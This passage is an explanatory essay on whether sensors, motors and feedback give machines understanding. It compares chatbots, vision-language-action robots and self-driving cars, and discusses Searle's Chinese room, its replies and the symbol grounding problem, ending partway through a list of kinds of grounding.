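# Do Sensors and Sensorimotor Feedback Give Machines Understanding or Creativity?

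## The machines compared and what understanding could mean

Robots and self-driving cars measure their surroundings, act on them and measure what happened next. A language model that works only with text does none of this. Philosophers, cognitive scientists and AI researchers disagree about whether a machine with cameras and motors can understand things that a machine fed on text cannot. Some researchers ask the same about creativity. The dispute is older than today's chatbots. Ziemke's *Are Robots Embodied?* dates the wide use of the word "embodiment" in cognitive science and AI to the mid-1980s. It also quotes the researchers Rolf Pfeifer and Christian Scheier, who claimed in 1999 that intelligence "requires a physical instantiation, a body", a view many of their colleagues never accepted.

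A chatbot can write a good paragraph about stopping distances and why to brake early on a wet road, but its answer doesn't slow a car. A robotaxi from Waymo, the driverless-car company, adjusts its speed, acceleration and braking when its software detects lower traction, without writing any explanation. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) describes this behavior, and also describes the car as telling snow, slush, ice and ordinary road surface apart and as navigating by what it "sees (and feels)". A fair part of the debate is about whether Waymo is justified in using those verbs.

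### What each machine takes in and puts out

A text-only model takes in text and produces text. Its developers train it to predict the next fragment of a text from the fragments before it. In use, it predicts one fragment at a time, adding each to its input before predicting the next. Whatever it contains about wet roads came from people who wrote about them. Most leading chatbots now accept pictures too, so text-only models matter mainly as a comparison, for finding out how much a model can do with words alone.

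A multimodal model also takes in images, sound or video. The most common kind, the vision-language model, learns from pictures and text gathered from the web and answers questions about pictures. It therefore processes light recorded by a camera, but someone pointed that camera, often years earlier, and the model's answers cannot move it.

A vision-language-action model starts life as a vision-language model, which engineers then train further until it puts out commands for a robot's motors. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey of 89 works, trace the type to RT-2, a Google model from 2023 that wrote robot actions as if they were words. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, presented Google DeepMind's most capable one to date in November 2026. Kadam and Parsa write such a model as a function,

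$$\pi(A_t \mid o_t), \qquad o_t = [I_t, \ell_t, q_t], \qquad A_t = [a_t, a_{t+1}, \dots, a_{t+H-1}].$$

The observation $o_t$ at time $t$ consists of images $I_t$ from one or more cameras, an instruction $\ell_t$ in ordinary language, and the robot's own state $q_t$, such as its joint angles and how far its gripper is open. Roboticists call sensing this state proprioception, the term physiologists use for people. The output $A_t$ is a "chunk" of the next $H$ motor commands. *MANGO* (2026), a paper on the automated testing of these robots, explains that the model converts images, words and joint angles into one shared internal code and predicts the chunk from it.

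Most of the robot-specific training comes from demonstrations, which people record by steering a robot remotely. For π0, a model by the company Physical Intelligence, Kadam and Parsa put this training data at about 10,000 hours. Such a robot has therefore learned from both the web and recordings of movement. Much of what it can do with the word "cup" may predate the robot, which complicates any claim that this ability comes from having a body.

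A self-driving car takes in more kinds of signal and far less language. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes what each sensor contributes. Lidar, which measures distance with laser light, provides the three-dimensional shape of the scene. Cameras capture the content of street signs and which traffic light is lit. Radar tracks how fast things are moving and works through heavy rain, fog and dust. The car also uses a detailed stored map. Its outputs are steering, acceleration and braking.

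### Sensors, actuators and loops

A sensor is a device whose state varies with some physical quantity, such as light, distance or force, and which passes that state on as a signal. An actuator, such as a motor or a brake, turns a signal into movement or force. Both definitions have unclear boundaries. Ziemke considered putting machines with sensors and motors in a separate category but decided against it, because it seemed too hard to separate sensors and motors from all the other channels through which a thing and its surroundings disturb each other. A keyboard is such a channel, so by a loose enough standard every chatbot has a sensor. It is still useful to distinguish a keyboard from a camera, because a keyboard delivers what a person has already put into words, while a camera delivers the scene whether or not anyone has described it.

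Kadam and Parsa's glossary defines open-loop control as executing a plan without new observations, and closed-loop control as using new observations at every step to correct course. A toaster on a timer is open loop, which is why it burns thin bread. A thermostat is closed loop because it measures the temperature of the room its boiler heats. Sensorimotor feedback is the general name for this second arrangement, in which a machine acts, senses what its action changed, and adjusts what it does next.

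Real robots fall between the toaster and the ideal. *rMuscle* (2026), a paper on making these models run faster, describes the cycle. The robot collects images, the instruction and its joint angles, the model computes a chunk of $S$ actions, and the robot executes them all before observing again. A task that takes $N$ rounds involves between $(N-1)S+1$ and $NS$ actions, so ten rounds with chunks of twenty involve 181 to 200 actions but only ten observations. According to *Catch Me If You Can* (2026), the robot ignores new sensor readings while a chunk is running.

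Engineers accept this because large models are slow. RT-2 made one to three decisions a second, while motors may need tens or hundreds of commands in that time. Chunks also keep small errors from compounding. The periods without new observations can be short. NVIDIA's GR00T N1 computes 16 actions at a time and issues 120 a second, so a robot that ran a whole chunk would go about 0.13 seconds without a new observation. A dropped cup would fall about nine centimetres in that time.

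Researchers describe much the same machines as both closed loop and open loop. *rMuscle* calls the cycle closed, while *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (AEI Team, 2026), a survey of robots built on large models, describes today's vision-language-action models as running open loop. Both descriptions are defensible because they concern different timescales. If someone moves the cup, the next chunk can start from the cup's new position, and to that extent the loop is closed. The AEI Team find that these models lack a step that compares the outcome the robot expected with the one it observed, works out what failed, and decides whether to retry, make a new plan or ask a person for help. This standard is more demanding and probably more relevant to questions about understanding, because registering that something has gone wrong is a bigger achievement than tracking a cup.

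### Three things that "having sensors" can mean

When people say that a machine has sensors, they may mean only that it receives sensory input while it runs. Or they may mean that it gets feedback from its own actions while it runs, or that such feedback has changed the machine through learning. A machine can have one of these without the others, but people often switch between these meanings within an argument.

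Waymo's tests of its driving software show the difference between sensory input and feedback. Engineers can replay recorded traffic, which the company says is "like stepping into a video replay". The other cars move, but they don't react to anything the software does. In a closed-loop simulation, they respond when it swerves or brakes. A multimodal model that processes dashcam footage may get rich sensory input, but as with the replayed traffic, none of that input depends on what the model does.

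A machine can also use feedback without learning from it. A robot trained only on human demonstrations adjusts its reach as the camera image changes, but its training data contain the consequences of people's choices and none of its own. If its internal settings stay fixed, it can correct a mistake and make the same one the next day. Some newer systems learn from their own attempts. Kadam and Parsa describe a method called RECAP, in which a model estimates how much better or worse than expected each action turned out, and the robot's controller then trains on those estimates. The training data combine human demonstrations, the robot's autonomous attempts and moments when an expert stepped in. Its developers applied it to folding laundry, making espresso and assembling boxes, and on the hardest of these tasks it more than doubled the robot's throughput and roughly halved its failure rate.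 These results are good evidence that practice helps, but because the method combines three kinds of data, they don't show how much the robot's own attempts contributed.

Software agents can have a closed feedback loop without a camera. A text-only model set to write programs can run its code, read the error message and revise, and developers can also train it on whether its programs worked. Anyone who thinks that feedback is what matters, and that cameras are incidental, should be willing to credit the coding agent with whatever feedback is supposed to provide. If they aren't, they presumably think that contact with the physical world is what matters.

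| Machine | Sensory input while running | Feedback from its own actions while running | Learning from such feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only chatbot | No | Only people's replies, as text | From people's ratings of its text; not from sensed effects |
| Text-only model as a coding agent | No | Yes, as text: error messages, test results | Yes, where developers train it on the results |
| Multimodal model answering questions | Yes, mostly recordings | No sensory feedback; its answers do not change the scene | Not from sensed effects |
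| Robot trained on demonstrations alone | Yes: cameras, joint angles | Yes, between chunks | No; it imitates people |
| Robot trained with RECAP | Yes | Yes, between chunks | Yes, in training between runs |
| Self-driving car | Yes: cameras, lidar, radar | Yes | Yes; simulated traffic that reacts makes it practical |

The rows describe typical uses, and a model can move to another row when its use changes. The AEI Team describe robots for which a general-purpose model writes code that uses cameras and motors. Such a model has acquired sensory feedback without anyone redesigning it.

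### Kinds of body

Having sensors is different from having a body. Ziemke distinguished five notions of embodiment, and Guckelsberger, Kantosalo and colleagues (2021) added a sixth in *Embodiment and Computational Creativity*, their review of research on creative machines. A common vocabulary was needed because most of the 36 papers they analysed did not explicitly define embodiment.

The broadest type is structural coupling, which requires only that a system and its surroundings can each change the other's state. Historical embodiment means that the system's present state results from past exchanges of this kind. A virtual body is simulated in a simulated world, like a video-game character's, and a physical body exerts real forces and is subject to them. Organismoid embodiment means having a shape or senses that resemble an animal's. Humanoid robots are the obvious example, but Ziemke also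 mentions a small wheeled robot whose two microphones were as far apart as a cricket's ears. A system has organismic embodiment if it maintains itself and its own boundary against disturbance, as a living cell does. Ziemke linked this type to living things, but Guckelsberger and colleagues allow that an artificial system might qualify.

The types of embodiment form only a loose hierarchy. Everything with virtual, physical or historical embodiment is also structurally coupled, but a physical machine need not have been shaped by its past. A chatbot in conversation arguably counts as structurally coupled. A self-driving car has physical embodiment, and one that learned from driving also has historical embodiment. Neither the chatbot nor the car maintains itself the way a cell does.

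So whether a system has a body is a poor test. Ziemke repeats the example of a granite outcrop in Antarctica, which is disturbed by the wind and disturbs it. The outcrop counts as both structurally coupled to its environment and physically embodied. Rodney Brooks, a pioneer of behaviour-based robotics, proposed a stricter requirement, which the outcrop does not meet. His 1990 "physical grounding hypothesis" holds that an intelligent system needs representations grounded in the physical world, and that building such a system requires connecting it to the world through sensors and actuators.

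### Four senses of understanding

"Understanding" is at least as ambiguous as "embodiment". People use it for four things that matter here, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

The most familiar kind of understanding is grasping what words mean. In *What Does It Mean for AI to Understand?* (Quanta Magazine, 2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell discussed the sentence "The sports car passed the mail truck because it was going slower." Working out what "it" refers to seems to take some knowledge of what sports cars and mail trucks are, what it means for one vehicle to pass another, and how vehicles move through the world with drivers who have their own plans. Computer scientists built a test out of such sentences, called the Winograd schema challenge. The best program in a 2016 competition got 58% right, barely better than guessing, but within a few years language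 models reached about 97% on one set, roughly the human level. Mitchell wasn't convinced that this showed understanding, because a model could have learned to associate "sports car" with "fast" from millions of sentences and guessed from that. Her objection is somewhat weaker now that models have improved across many kinds of task, but a high score still has more than one possible explanation.

The question is harder to settle because theorists disagree about what meaning is. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) contrasts theories on which meaning depends on a link between words and things outside language with theories on which it lies in the relations among words or concepts. On the relational view, part of grasping "dog" is being able to infer "animal". A text-only model has much better prospects of grasping meaning on that view than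 on the other.

Practical understanding is knowing how to do something. A driver who slows down on wet leaves has it, even if they can't state any facts about friction. The test is whether someone copes when circumstances vary, so success in one fixed setting is weak evidence. A robot arm that can put a bowl on a plate only until someone moves the plate has something closer to a routine than a skill. Kadam and Parsa review findings that some vision-language-action models with near-perfect scores on a standard benchmark fail after small changes to the scene.

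Another kind of understanding is grasping causes, which includes knowing what would have happened if things had been different. A crash investigator uses it to conclude that a car would have stopped in time on a dry road. This differs from prediction. A system could forecast skids from umbrellas alone, because umbrellas predict wet roads very well, but removing the umbrellas would not dry the road. The AEI Team make the same distinction for robots, between forecasting a scene under the observed conditions and working out how the outcome would change under different starting conditions. To work out whether a mug would have slipped if it had been full, a robot needs some representation of weight and grip. A world model, an internal representation that predicts how things will change, may or may not contain one.

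The last sense is the felt experience of understanding, as when someone gets a joke or a proof suddenly makes sense. The feeling is an unreliable guide to the other three senses, since people often feel they understand when they don't. In machines it is also the hardest to find evidence for. As Freire and colleagues point out, language models can produce fluent reports of feeling and understanding, but these reports don't show that the models experience anything. The expert surveys they cite cover consciousness in general rather than this feeling, but give a rough idea of how likely experts think machine experience is. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, about 3% accepted or leaned towards the view that AI systems of the time were conscious, and 82% rejected it or leaned against it. In a separate survey, AI researchers' median estimate of the probability that systems with subjective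 experience exist was 1% for 2024, 25% for 2034 and 70% for 2100.

A machine that lacks the feeling might still understand in some other sense. Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, leaves room for this by separating thinking from experience. He describes "pure thinkers", hypothetical beings that think but have no senses, and observes that they could exist even if all conscious experience were sensory, as long as a being with no conscious experience can think. Not everyone will accept that condition, but those who do have no reason to treat the missing feeling as proof that the machine understands nothing.

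### Necessary, sufficient or helpful

Claims about sensors also vary in strength. The claim may be that sensors are necessary, so that no machine without them understands; that they are sufficient, so that any machine with them understands; or only that they help. One clear counterexample refutes a claim of necessity or sufficiency. Testing whether sensors help requires a comparison, ideally between machines alike in every other respect, and such pairs are hard to find. Three meanings of "having sensors", four senses of "understanding" and three strengths of claim make thirty-six possible positions, so two people who think they disagree may well hold compatible positions.

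The claim that understanding requires sensors is close to true by definition for practical understanding of roads, because no driver can cope with changing surfaces without information about them. For the meanings of words, the claim is substantive and disputed. Mitchell endorsed it in Quanta Magazine, writing that "a machine exposed only to language cannot gain such an understanding", and it seems more plausible for "slippery" than for "prime number". For grasping what follows from what, there is at least a candidate counterexample. Freire and colleagues describe an experiment by Li and colleagues, who trained a small language model solely to predict legal moves in Othello. The model developed an internal representation of the board, and its behaviour changed when the researchers altered that representation. So a system without any senses acquired a working model of a small world, which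 it could use to tell which moves were legal. A defender of the claim can reply that a list of moves determines everything there is to know about an Othello position, while no amount of writing about a road determines how slippery it is tonight. That seems right to a point, but it leaves the claim false for Othello and unsettled for roads.

The claim that sensors are sufficient for understanding is weakest when "having sensors" means only receiving input, since even a security camera does that. A thermostat also has feedback. A generous philosopher might grant it a little practical understanding of one room, but hardly anyone would say that it knows what "warm" means. The claim is strongest for a robot that combines input, feedback and learning, like the laundry-folding robots trained with RECAP. If such a robot can handle garments and rooms it has never encountered, it has practical understanding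 of laundry in the sense defined above. This would not settle whether it understands the word "shirt" or whether folding one feels like anything to it.

The claim that sensors help is the most modest and has the most direct evidence, at least for practical tasks. Kadam and Parsa report an experiment in which the developers of π0.5, a successor to π0, trained versions of it with different kinds of data left out. Data from other robots and environments mattered for performance in homes the robot had never been in. Web data helped mainly with objects missing from the robot recordings, and its effect on overall task success was not statistically significant. Robot experience and web data thus seem to have contributed different things, as one would expect if practical understanding and knowledge of what things are called can grow separately. The experiment measured only household tasks, so it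 cannot show whether a robot's experience improves its grasp of language. There is also no agreed way to measure the felt experience of understanding in a machine, so for now no comparison could show whether sensors help with that.

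## Whether cameras and motors answer the Chinese room argument

The best-known argument that a computer can't understand language just by running a program comes from the philosopher John Searle. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) aimed it at software by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one of Searle's examples, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. A person asked whether the man ate the hamburger would say no, although the story never mentions this. Schank's programs could draw similar conclusions, and some researchers held that the programs literally understood the stories.

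Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself alone in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. He uses the rules to match the characters that come in with characters to send out, identifying each one only by its shape. Unknown to him, the people outside call what they send in "questions", what he sends back "answers", and the rules "the program". Eventually his answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he still doesn't know what any of them mean. Searle reasoned that a computer running the program has nothing that he lacks, so it doesn't understand Chinese either.

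Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, condensed the argument into three premises and a conclusion:

1. Computer programs are formal: they operate on symbols by their form, without reference to what the symbols mean.
2. Minds have meanings: thoughts are about things.
3. Manipulating symbols by their form is not enough for meaning.
4. Therefore, running a program is not enough for having a mind.

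The Chinese room thought experiment supports premise 3. Searle concluded only that nothing could understand solely because it runs the right program, which is a narrower claim than the one he is often credited with. He thought that human beings are machines and that they obviously think, and he left open whether something made of silicon could think too. His conclusion also leaves open whether a program plus something else could understand, and a camera is an obvious candidate for the addition.

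Premise 1 is also about programs, but it is a running machine that answers the questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* repeats a parody by Chalmers in which following a recipe is not enough to make a cake, because recipes are formal, form is not enough for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly. Searle would presumably answer that a baker adds flour and heat, while a computer adds nothing relevant to meaning, but that claim about computers needs a separate argument.

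### The man and the system

The most common objection, known as the "systems reply", is that the whole system of man, rules and notes understands Chinese, even though the man, who acts as its processor, does not. Searle responded by imagining that the man memorises everything and works outdoors. The whole system is then inside the man, and he still doesn't understand Chinese, so Searle concluded that the system doesn't either.

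This assumes that nothing inside a person can do what the person can't. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Jack Copeland argued against this by pointing out that parts of our brains solve the equations needed to catch a cricket ball, even if we couldn't solve them ourselves. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, made a similar point in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980). He called the man Mr. Hyde and the process he carries out in his head Dr. Jekyll. Everyone agrees that Hyde knows no Chinese, but McCarthy contended that Jekyll might, if he met certain other conditions for understanding.

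The philosopher Daniel Dennett insisted that he understands English and his brain doesn't. Searle replied that this was like saying that he digests pizza and his stomach doesn't. In an exchange in The New York Review of Books, Dennett suggested replacing "digest" with "enjoy" and asking which part of Searle enjoys the pizza.

Dennett seems to have the stronger argument in that exchange, but it does little to support the systems reply. It shows that the man's ignorance does not prove that nothing in the room understands, but it gives no reason to think that something does. Searle could still say, as he did in 1980, that the only evidence is the quality of the answers, and he was disputing whether good answers are sufficient evidence.

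### The robot reply and Searle's answer

Another explanation for the room's lack of understanding is that it is cut off from the world. Most people know what a hamburger is because they have seen or eaten one, or had it explained in terms of things they have seen and eaten. The robot reply, which Searle attributed to researchers at Yale, therefore puts the computer inside a robot with a television camera, arms and legs. The robot walks around, hammers nails and does something very much like eating and drinking. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* explains that, on this view, the robot's symbols get their meaning from causal relations to the things they apply to.

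Searle pointed out that this already gives up the position he was attacking. If the robot needs causal contact with the world, then thinking isn't just the manipulation of symbols. That's a fair point against anyone defending Schank's programs, but someone who only wants to know whether robots can understand has no reason to mind the concession. Searle also had an answer for them, which modifies the thought experiment:

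1. Take the computer out of the robot and put Searle, in his room, in its place.
2. Some of the symbols he receives now come from the robot's camera. In 1980 Searle described these as more Chinese symbols. In a later telling they are binary digits on a ticker tape. Either way, he doesn't know where they come from.
3. Some of the symbols he sends out drive the motors in the robot's arms and legs. He doesn't know this either.
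4. He has more rules to follow, but following them teaches him nothing about what any symbol means.
5. So he still understands nothing, and neither does the robot, which moves only as its wiring and program dictate.

Steps 1 to 4 seem right and fit today's robots fairly well. A person could in principle do a vision-language-action model's arithmetic by hand, but could not tell from the arithmetic that they were moving a cup.

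In practice the man inside the robot would be hopelessly slow. This matters more than in the original room, where he could still answer a written question late, because a robot that takes a year to close its hand will drop the cup. Dennett thought speed was essential to intelligence, because a creature that can't keep up with its surroundings can't fend for itself. If understanding means practical understanding, a robot with a slow man inside it doesn't have the abilities of the robot it replaced. Searle could reply that we may imagine the man working as fast as we like. That reply seems good enough for the meanings of words, since it is hard to see how speed alone could give a symbol meaning.

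The weakness is in step 5, which goes from what the man understands to what the robot understands.

### The robot and the system together

Searle answered the systems reply by imagining that the man memorises the rule book and so contains the whole system. The same answer doesn't work for a robot, because the man can't memorise a camera or a pair of legs, and a good part of the system stays outside him.

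The philosopher Georges Rey therefore combined the two replies in 1986, arguing that the whole robot understands, including the parts that sense and act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates why the robot and the man inside it look like different candidates for understanding. If someone asks the robot in Chinese what it sees, it might mention an old friend standing in front of it. If someone phones Searle inside the robot and asks him the same question in English, he will complain that he sees the same four walls. Searle is also not guilty if the robot destroys part of Tokyo while he follows his rules, unaware of what it is doing.

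Searle had considered a stronger case, in which the robot's computer simulates a human brain and its behaviour is indistinguishable from a person's. He agreed that we would be unable to resist crediting this robot with understanding if we knew nothing more about it. But if we discovered that a man inside was shuffling symbols he couldn't read, we would regard it as "an ingenious mechanical dummy". He thought we credit dogs with understanding because we can't make sense of their behaviour without doing so and can see that they are made of much the same stuff as we are.

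Combining the replies weakens the inference from the man to the robot. Searle can still deny that the robot understands on the grounds that its processing is formal, but this assumes that formal processing connected to sensors and motors is not enough for meaning, which is what the modified thought experiment was meant to show. At this point, neither side has an argument that should persuade the other.

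The philosopher Tim Crane proposed a different variation, in which Searle memorises the rules and then goes to live among Chinese speakers. Crane argued that Searle would probably soon work out what the symbols mean. No doubt he would, but he would be using his own eyes and a mind that already understands English. The example supports the modest claim that senses help a mind learn meanings, but it doesn't show that a program with a camera would acquire a mind.

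### Fodor's causal reply

Jerry Fodor, a leading defender of the view that thinking is computation, objected on other grounds. In his 1980 commentary, he granted that running the same program as a brain does not by itself give a machine beliefs. But he thought a robot could have beliefs about the world if its internal states had the right kind of causal connections to things outside it. He argued that a connection running through a man in the robot's head is not the right kind. In his view, Searle had shown at most that this one connection fails and was wrong to conclude that all of them do.

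On a causal view of reference, a machine's symbols can refer to things even if nobody inside the machine knows about the causal connection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a robot that produces the sentence "I am now in the clock-room". On this view, the sentence is about that particular robot because the robot's location helped to cause it, and a listener who thinks it refers to another robot is mistaken. By the same reasoning, a man inside the robot who thinks its symbols refer to nothing could also be mistaken.

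Fodor's reply shows that Searle's argument can be sound and a robot can still understand, because all three premises may be true of programs and a robot is more than its program. Searle could still deny that causal connections ever amount to meaning. Hamburgers might reliably cause a certain symbol in the robot without the symbol meaning anything *to* the robot. He could also say that Fodor hadn't identified the right connections, as Fodor admitted.

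Fodor's treatment of the man is also awkward. If two robots behave identically, but one is run by a chip and the other by a very fast Searle, Fodor seems committed to saying that only the first has beliefs. In 1991 he changed his argument and held that a man who deliberately follows the steps of a program isn't running it, because running a program requires each symbol to directly cause the next step. Searle called this perhaps the most desperate criticism he had received. A causal theorist would probably do better to accept that both robots mean hamburgers by their hamburger symbol, and that Searle doesn't know what he is part of. That position is consistent, though many people will find it hard to believe.

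### Harnad's reply: sensing is not computing

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad thinks that Searle's argument works against programs but not against robots. Harnad (2001) argues in *Minds, Machines and Searle 2* that normally nobody can check whether something else has a mind, because nobody can become that other thing. But if mental states are computational states, then any two systems running the same program are in the same mental state, so Searle can run the program himself and check whether he is in that state. Harnad calls this "Searle's Periscope", and it works only if running the program is all there is to the mental state.

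Sensing requires a transducer, which converts one physical quantity into another, as a camera chip converts light into electric charge. Rearranging symbols by rules can't do this. In *Minds, Machines and Searle*, Harnad (1989) gave the example of a thermostat, where a computer could replace the part that controls when the heating switches on, but not the thermometer or the furnace. Similarly, if Searle sits inside the robot and receives digits from its camera, he is only part of the system, so his failure to understand doesn't settle what the whole system understands. He could do the camera's job by looking out with his own eyes, but then he would see the hamburger.

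Harnad adds that connecting a computer permanently to sensors and motors fixes what some of its states stand for. The numbers in a general-purpose computer could represent temperatures or share prices, depending on who is using it, but numbers that come from a camera and guide a robot's hand towards a cup are much harder to reinterpret as share prices.

Searle could reply that the camera only supplies more digits, which are as meaningless to the man in the room as the Chinese symbols. Harnad answers that our eyes and ears also turn light and sound into code, so if coded input rules out meaning in a robot, it rules it out in us. This shows that coded input doesn't prevent understanding, but it doesn't show what turns the code into understanding, which Searle would attribute to specific biological processes in the brain.

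A more serious problem is that the reply may protect too many machines from Searle's argument. A keyboard is also a transducer, and hardly anyone thinks it saves a chatbot. So the amount and kind of work that sensing does must matter. Harnad appears to agree. On a 2023 course page, *What's Wrong and Right About Searle's Chinese Room Argument?*, he told students that the robot reply and Searle's answer are both inadequate, because sensing and moving are not an accessory to plug into a computer. He thought even today's robots are more than computers with cameras and wheels. But many of them turn light into numbers at the camera and compute nearly everything after that, and it isn't obvious how well his argument protects such a design from Searle's.

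Harnad also proposed a harder test than Alan Turing's. Turing, a mathematician, had suggested that a machine should count as intelligent if people exchanging written messages with it can't tell it from a person. Harnad calls this T2 and compares it to requiring an artificial duck only to quack. T3, his robotic version, is like requiring the duck to walk, swim and do everything else that ducks do as well, although its insides may be different. To pass T3, a machine would have to talk about things in the world and also recognise, handle, sort and name them as well as we do, for a lifetime. The laundry-folding robots described above are far from passing T3.

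In 1989 Harnad suspected that no machine could pass even the written test without drawing on sensory and motor abilities. Text-only models have made this less plausible because they can converse about almost anything, though his version of the test is also meant to last a lifetime. His argument for preferring T3 doesn't depend on that suspicion. Searle can't take the place of the entire system in T3, so the Chinese room argument can't count against a robot that passes. Harnad claims only that no better test of what the robot can do is available, not that passing would prove it had a mind, so Searle could still call it an ingenious dummy.

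### Whether newer machines change the argument

Searle always granted that a machine might behave perfectly, so a machine's performance can't refute him unless that performance is itself the understanding in question. His opponents used to complain that no program could do what he imagined. Now that chatbots are fluent in Chinese, some think machines have refuted him. The philosopher Paul Thagard made this claim in 2013 about self-driving cars. Searle had listed his own car among the things that understand "exactly nothing", and an autonomous car certainly does more than that one did. But he could accept that it copes with roads and still deny that it understands what any road sign means.

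Nonzero's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things* makes a more detailed case, based on how language models work, that they have semantics as well as syntax. In the room, rules connect one string of symbols directly to another. A language model instead gives each word a position in a space with thousands of dimensions. The article illustrates this with two dimensions, deadliness and speed, which put "rattlesnake" at (8, 3) and "tiger" at (10, 10). In a real model, "shoe" lies closer to "boot" than to "tree". The article attributes semantics to the model because these positions reflect features of the things themselves.

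In 1990 Searle extended his argument to neural networks by replacing the room with a "Chinese gym" full of English speakers who carry out a network's operations. None of them understands Chinese. The man in the original room could do the same calculations one at a time, so the network computes nothing that he couldn't, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Knowing that a symbol has the coordinates (8, 3), for example, would not tell him that it stands for rattlesnakes or that they bite.

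The systems reply has become more plausible. Searle described the Chinese-speaking subsystem as knowing only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". That is a poor description of a system with an elaborate internal map of how tigers, snakes and shoes are related. Anyone who thinks that meaning lies largely in such relations can now point to a specific structure that encodes them.

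The article addresses the objection that relations among words don't connect "apple" to any apple. It argues that multimodal models do make the connection, because a model shown an apple through a phone's camera will name it and suggest desserts. This is essentially the robot reply without the motors, so Searle's answer and the objections to that answer apply here too. The article therefore goes too far in calling language models "fatal" to the Chinese room. It also defines understanding as information processing comparable to what happens in human brains when people understand, and deliberately sets experience aside. Someone who accepts that definition has already rejected much of what makes the thought experiment persuasive.

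### What the argument depends on

Searle's 1980 paper mentions consciousness only in passing and mostly discusses "intentionality", the philosophers' word for being about something. By 2010 he described his conclusion as being about consciousness too. Harnad thinks the argument depended on consciousness all along, because the man's report that he doesn't understand Chinese is decisive only if people can tell whether they understand. This seems right, since it is much harder for a man to be wrong about whether Chinese seems meaningful to him than about what causes a symbol.

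If understanding is only that kind of inner experience, cameras and motors don't help the robot. They give the man more symbols, and nothing about a camera suggests that it would give the robot experience either. Harnad himself has argued that a robot whose symbols are connected to the world could still lack feeling. If understanding depends at least partly on relations to the world, the man's report doesn't settle the question, because he can't tell by introspection what his symbols are connected to. Sensors could then give a machine understanding it would otherwise lack, even if Searle was right that no program understands just by running. The machine may not need its own sensors for this, though, since a text-only model learns from people who have seen hamburgers.

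## Whether words need sensors to be about the world

A text-only model learns the word "hamburger" from text written by people who have seen hamburgers. Whether that is enough to make the model's word about hamburgers is a version of what Harnad, in 1990, called the symbol grounding problem. If a computer handles symbols only by their shape, as Searle argued, it is hard to see how the symbols could stand for anything without the people who read its output.

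### The Chinese-Chinese dictionary

Harnad illustrated the problem by imagining someone who has to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each entry explains one string of characters using other strings, which have their own entries. A reader who knew English might eventually crack this like a code, so the relevant case is a learner who knows no language at all. The philosophers Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) explain in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that such a learner could find out which characters go with which, but seems to have no way to get off the "merry-go-round" and reach the things the words refer to.

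Harnad's solution was to tie some words to the senses. He thought a machine would need internal copies of the patterns that objects project onto its sensors. To tell apples from tomatoes, it would also need to extract from these patterns the features that stay the same across things of one kind. The names of basic categories would attach to these features, and the machine could then learn other words from definitions. Harnad expected neural networks to extract the features.

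*Language writ large*, Harnad's 2025 paper written as a dialogue with GPT-4, describes how someone might learn such a category. A castaway lives on an island where the only food is mushrooms, some of them poisonous. The castaway learns which colours, shapes and smells to avoid by eating the mushrooms and sometimes falling ill, without using any words. Someone who already knew the difference could have explained it, but the explanation would only work if the castaway knew what the words for those colours, shapes and smells referred to. Harnad calls learning from the mushrooms direct grounding and learning from the explanation indirect grounding. He accepts that people learn most of their words indirectly, but claims that some words must be grounded directly.

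He and his colleagues also worked out how many words a person must learn outside a dictionary before learning the rest from its definitions. They treated the dictionary as a network, with an arrow running from each word used in a definition to the word it defines, so circular definitions form loops. They then looked for the smallest set of words whose removal leaves no loops, called a minimum feedback vertex set, and found that it contained about 1,000 words. Someone who knew those words could learn all the others by reading definitions in the right order. Many different sets of that size would work, all drawn from a core containing about a tenth of the dictionary's words.

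Harnad warns against treating these 1,000 words as a syllabus. Lexicographers write for adults, and children probably ground far more words directly than the minimum. In his view, words like "if" don't need grounding, because they have no referents and a learner can pick up their use from how they occur in sentences.

Harnad argues that text-only models have no direct grounding because they can't recognise or handle anything, and no indirect grounding because that has to start from direct grounding. He says that GPT-4 lacks grounding "completely, not partially". It can explain a new word to a person in a way the person understands, but so can a dictionary. Harnad admits he is surprised by how well such models perform. One of his guesses is that the overall pattern of what people do and don't say may resemble the world they are talking about, even though a single sentence like "the cat is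 on the mat" looks nothing like a cat on a mat. He supposes that a large enough model can detect this resemblance.

### The octopus on the telegraph cable

In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied a similar argument to language models. In their thought experiment, two English speakers stranded on neighbouring islands exchange messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A superintelligent octopus that knows no English taps the cable and learns the statistical patterns in the messages. It then cuts the cable and starts answering the messages itself. It has never seen a coconut or a tree above water, and it may not realise that the signals mean anything. Bender and Koller took meaning to be a relation between expressions and what a speaker intends to communicate, and concluded that a system that receives only the expressions cannot learn that relation.

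They expected the octopus to be found out if a castaway asked how to build a coconut catapult, because it had never perceived the objects involved and so could give no useful reply. That prediction now looks wrong, because language models answer such questions quite plausibly. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore consider an octopus whose replies are so good that the castaways never detect it. Even then, many people feel that the messages mean something only because a castaway reads them.

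It is less clear how far to trust this feeling. Readers of the story have to imagine that the octopus gives sound advice about catapults and that its head contains only statistics about signals. But to give sound advice on enough subjects, it might need internal states that correspond rather closely to coconuts, ropes and trees. A defender of the octopus test can grant this and reply that correspondence is not reference, since the same structure might fit something else. The remaining question is what makes an internal state about one thing in particular.

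### Five things called grounding

Coelho Mollo and Millière think the debate has been confused because researchers use "grounding" for at least five things:

- Referential grounding connects a representation to something in the world. The word "Paris" and a map of Paris both have it, because both are about the city.
- Sensorimotor grounding connects a word to sensory and motor representations in the same system. "Football" might be linked to the look of a pitch, the sound of a ball and the movements of kicking.
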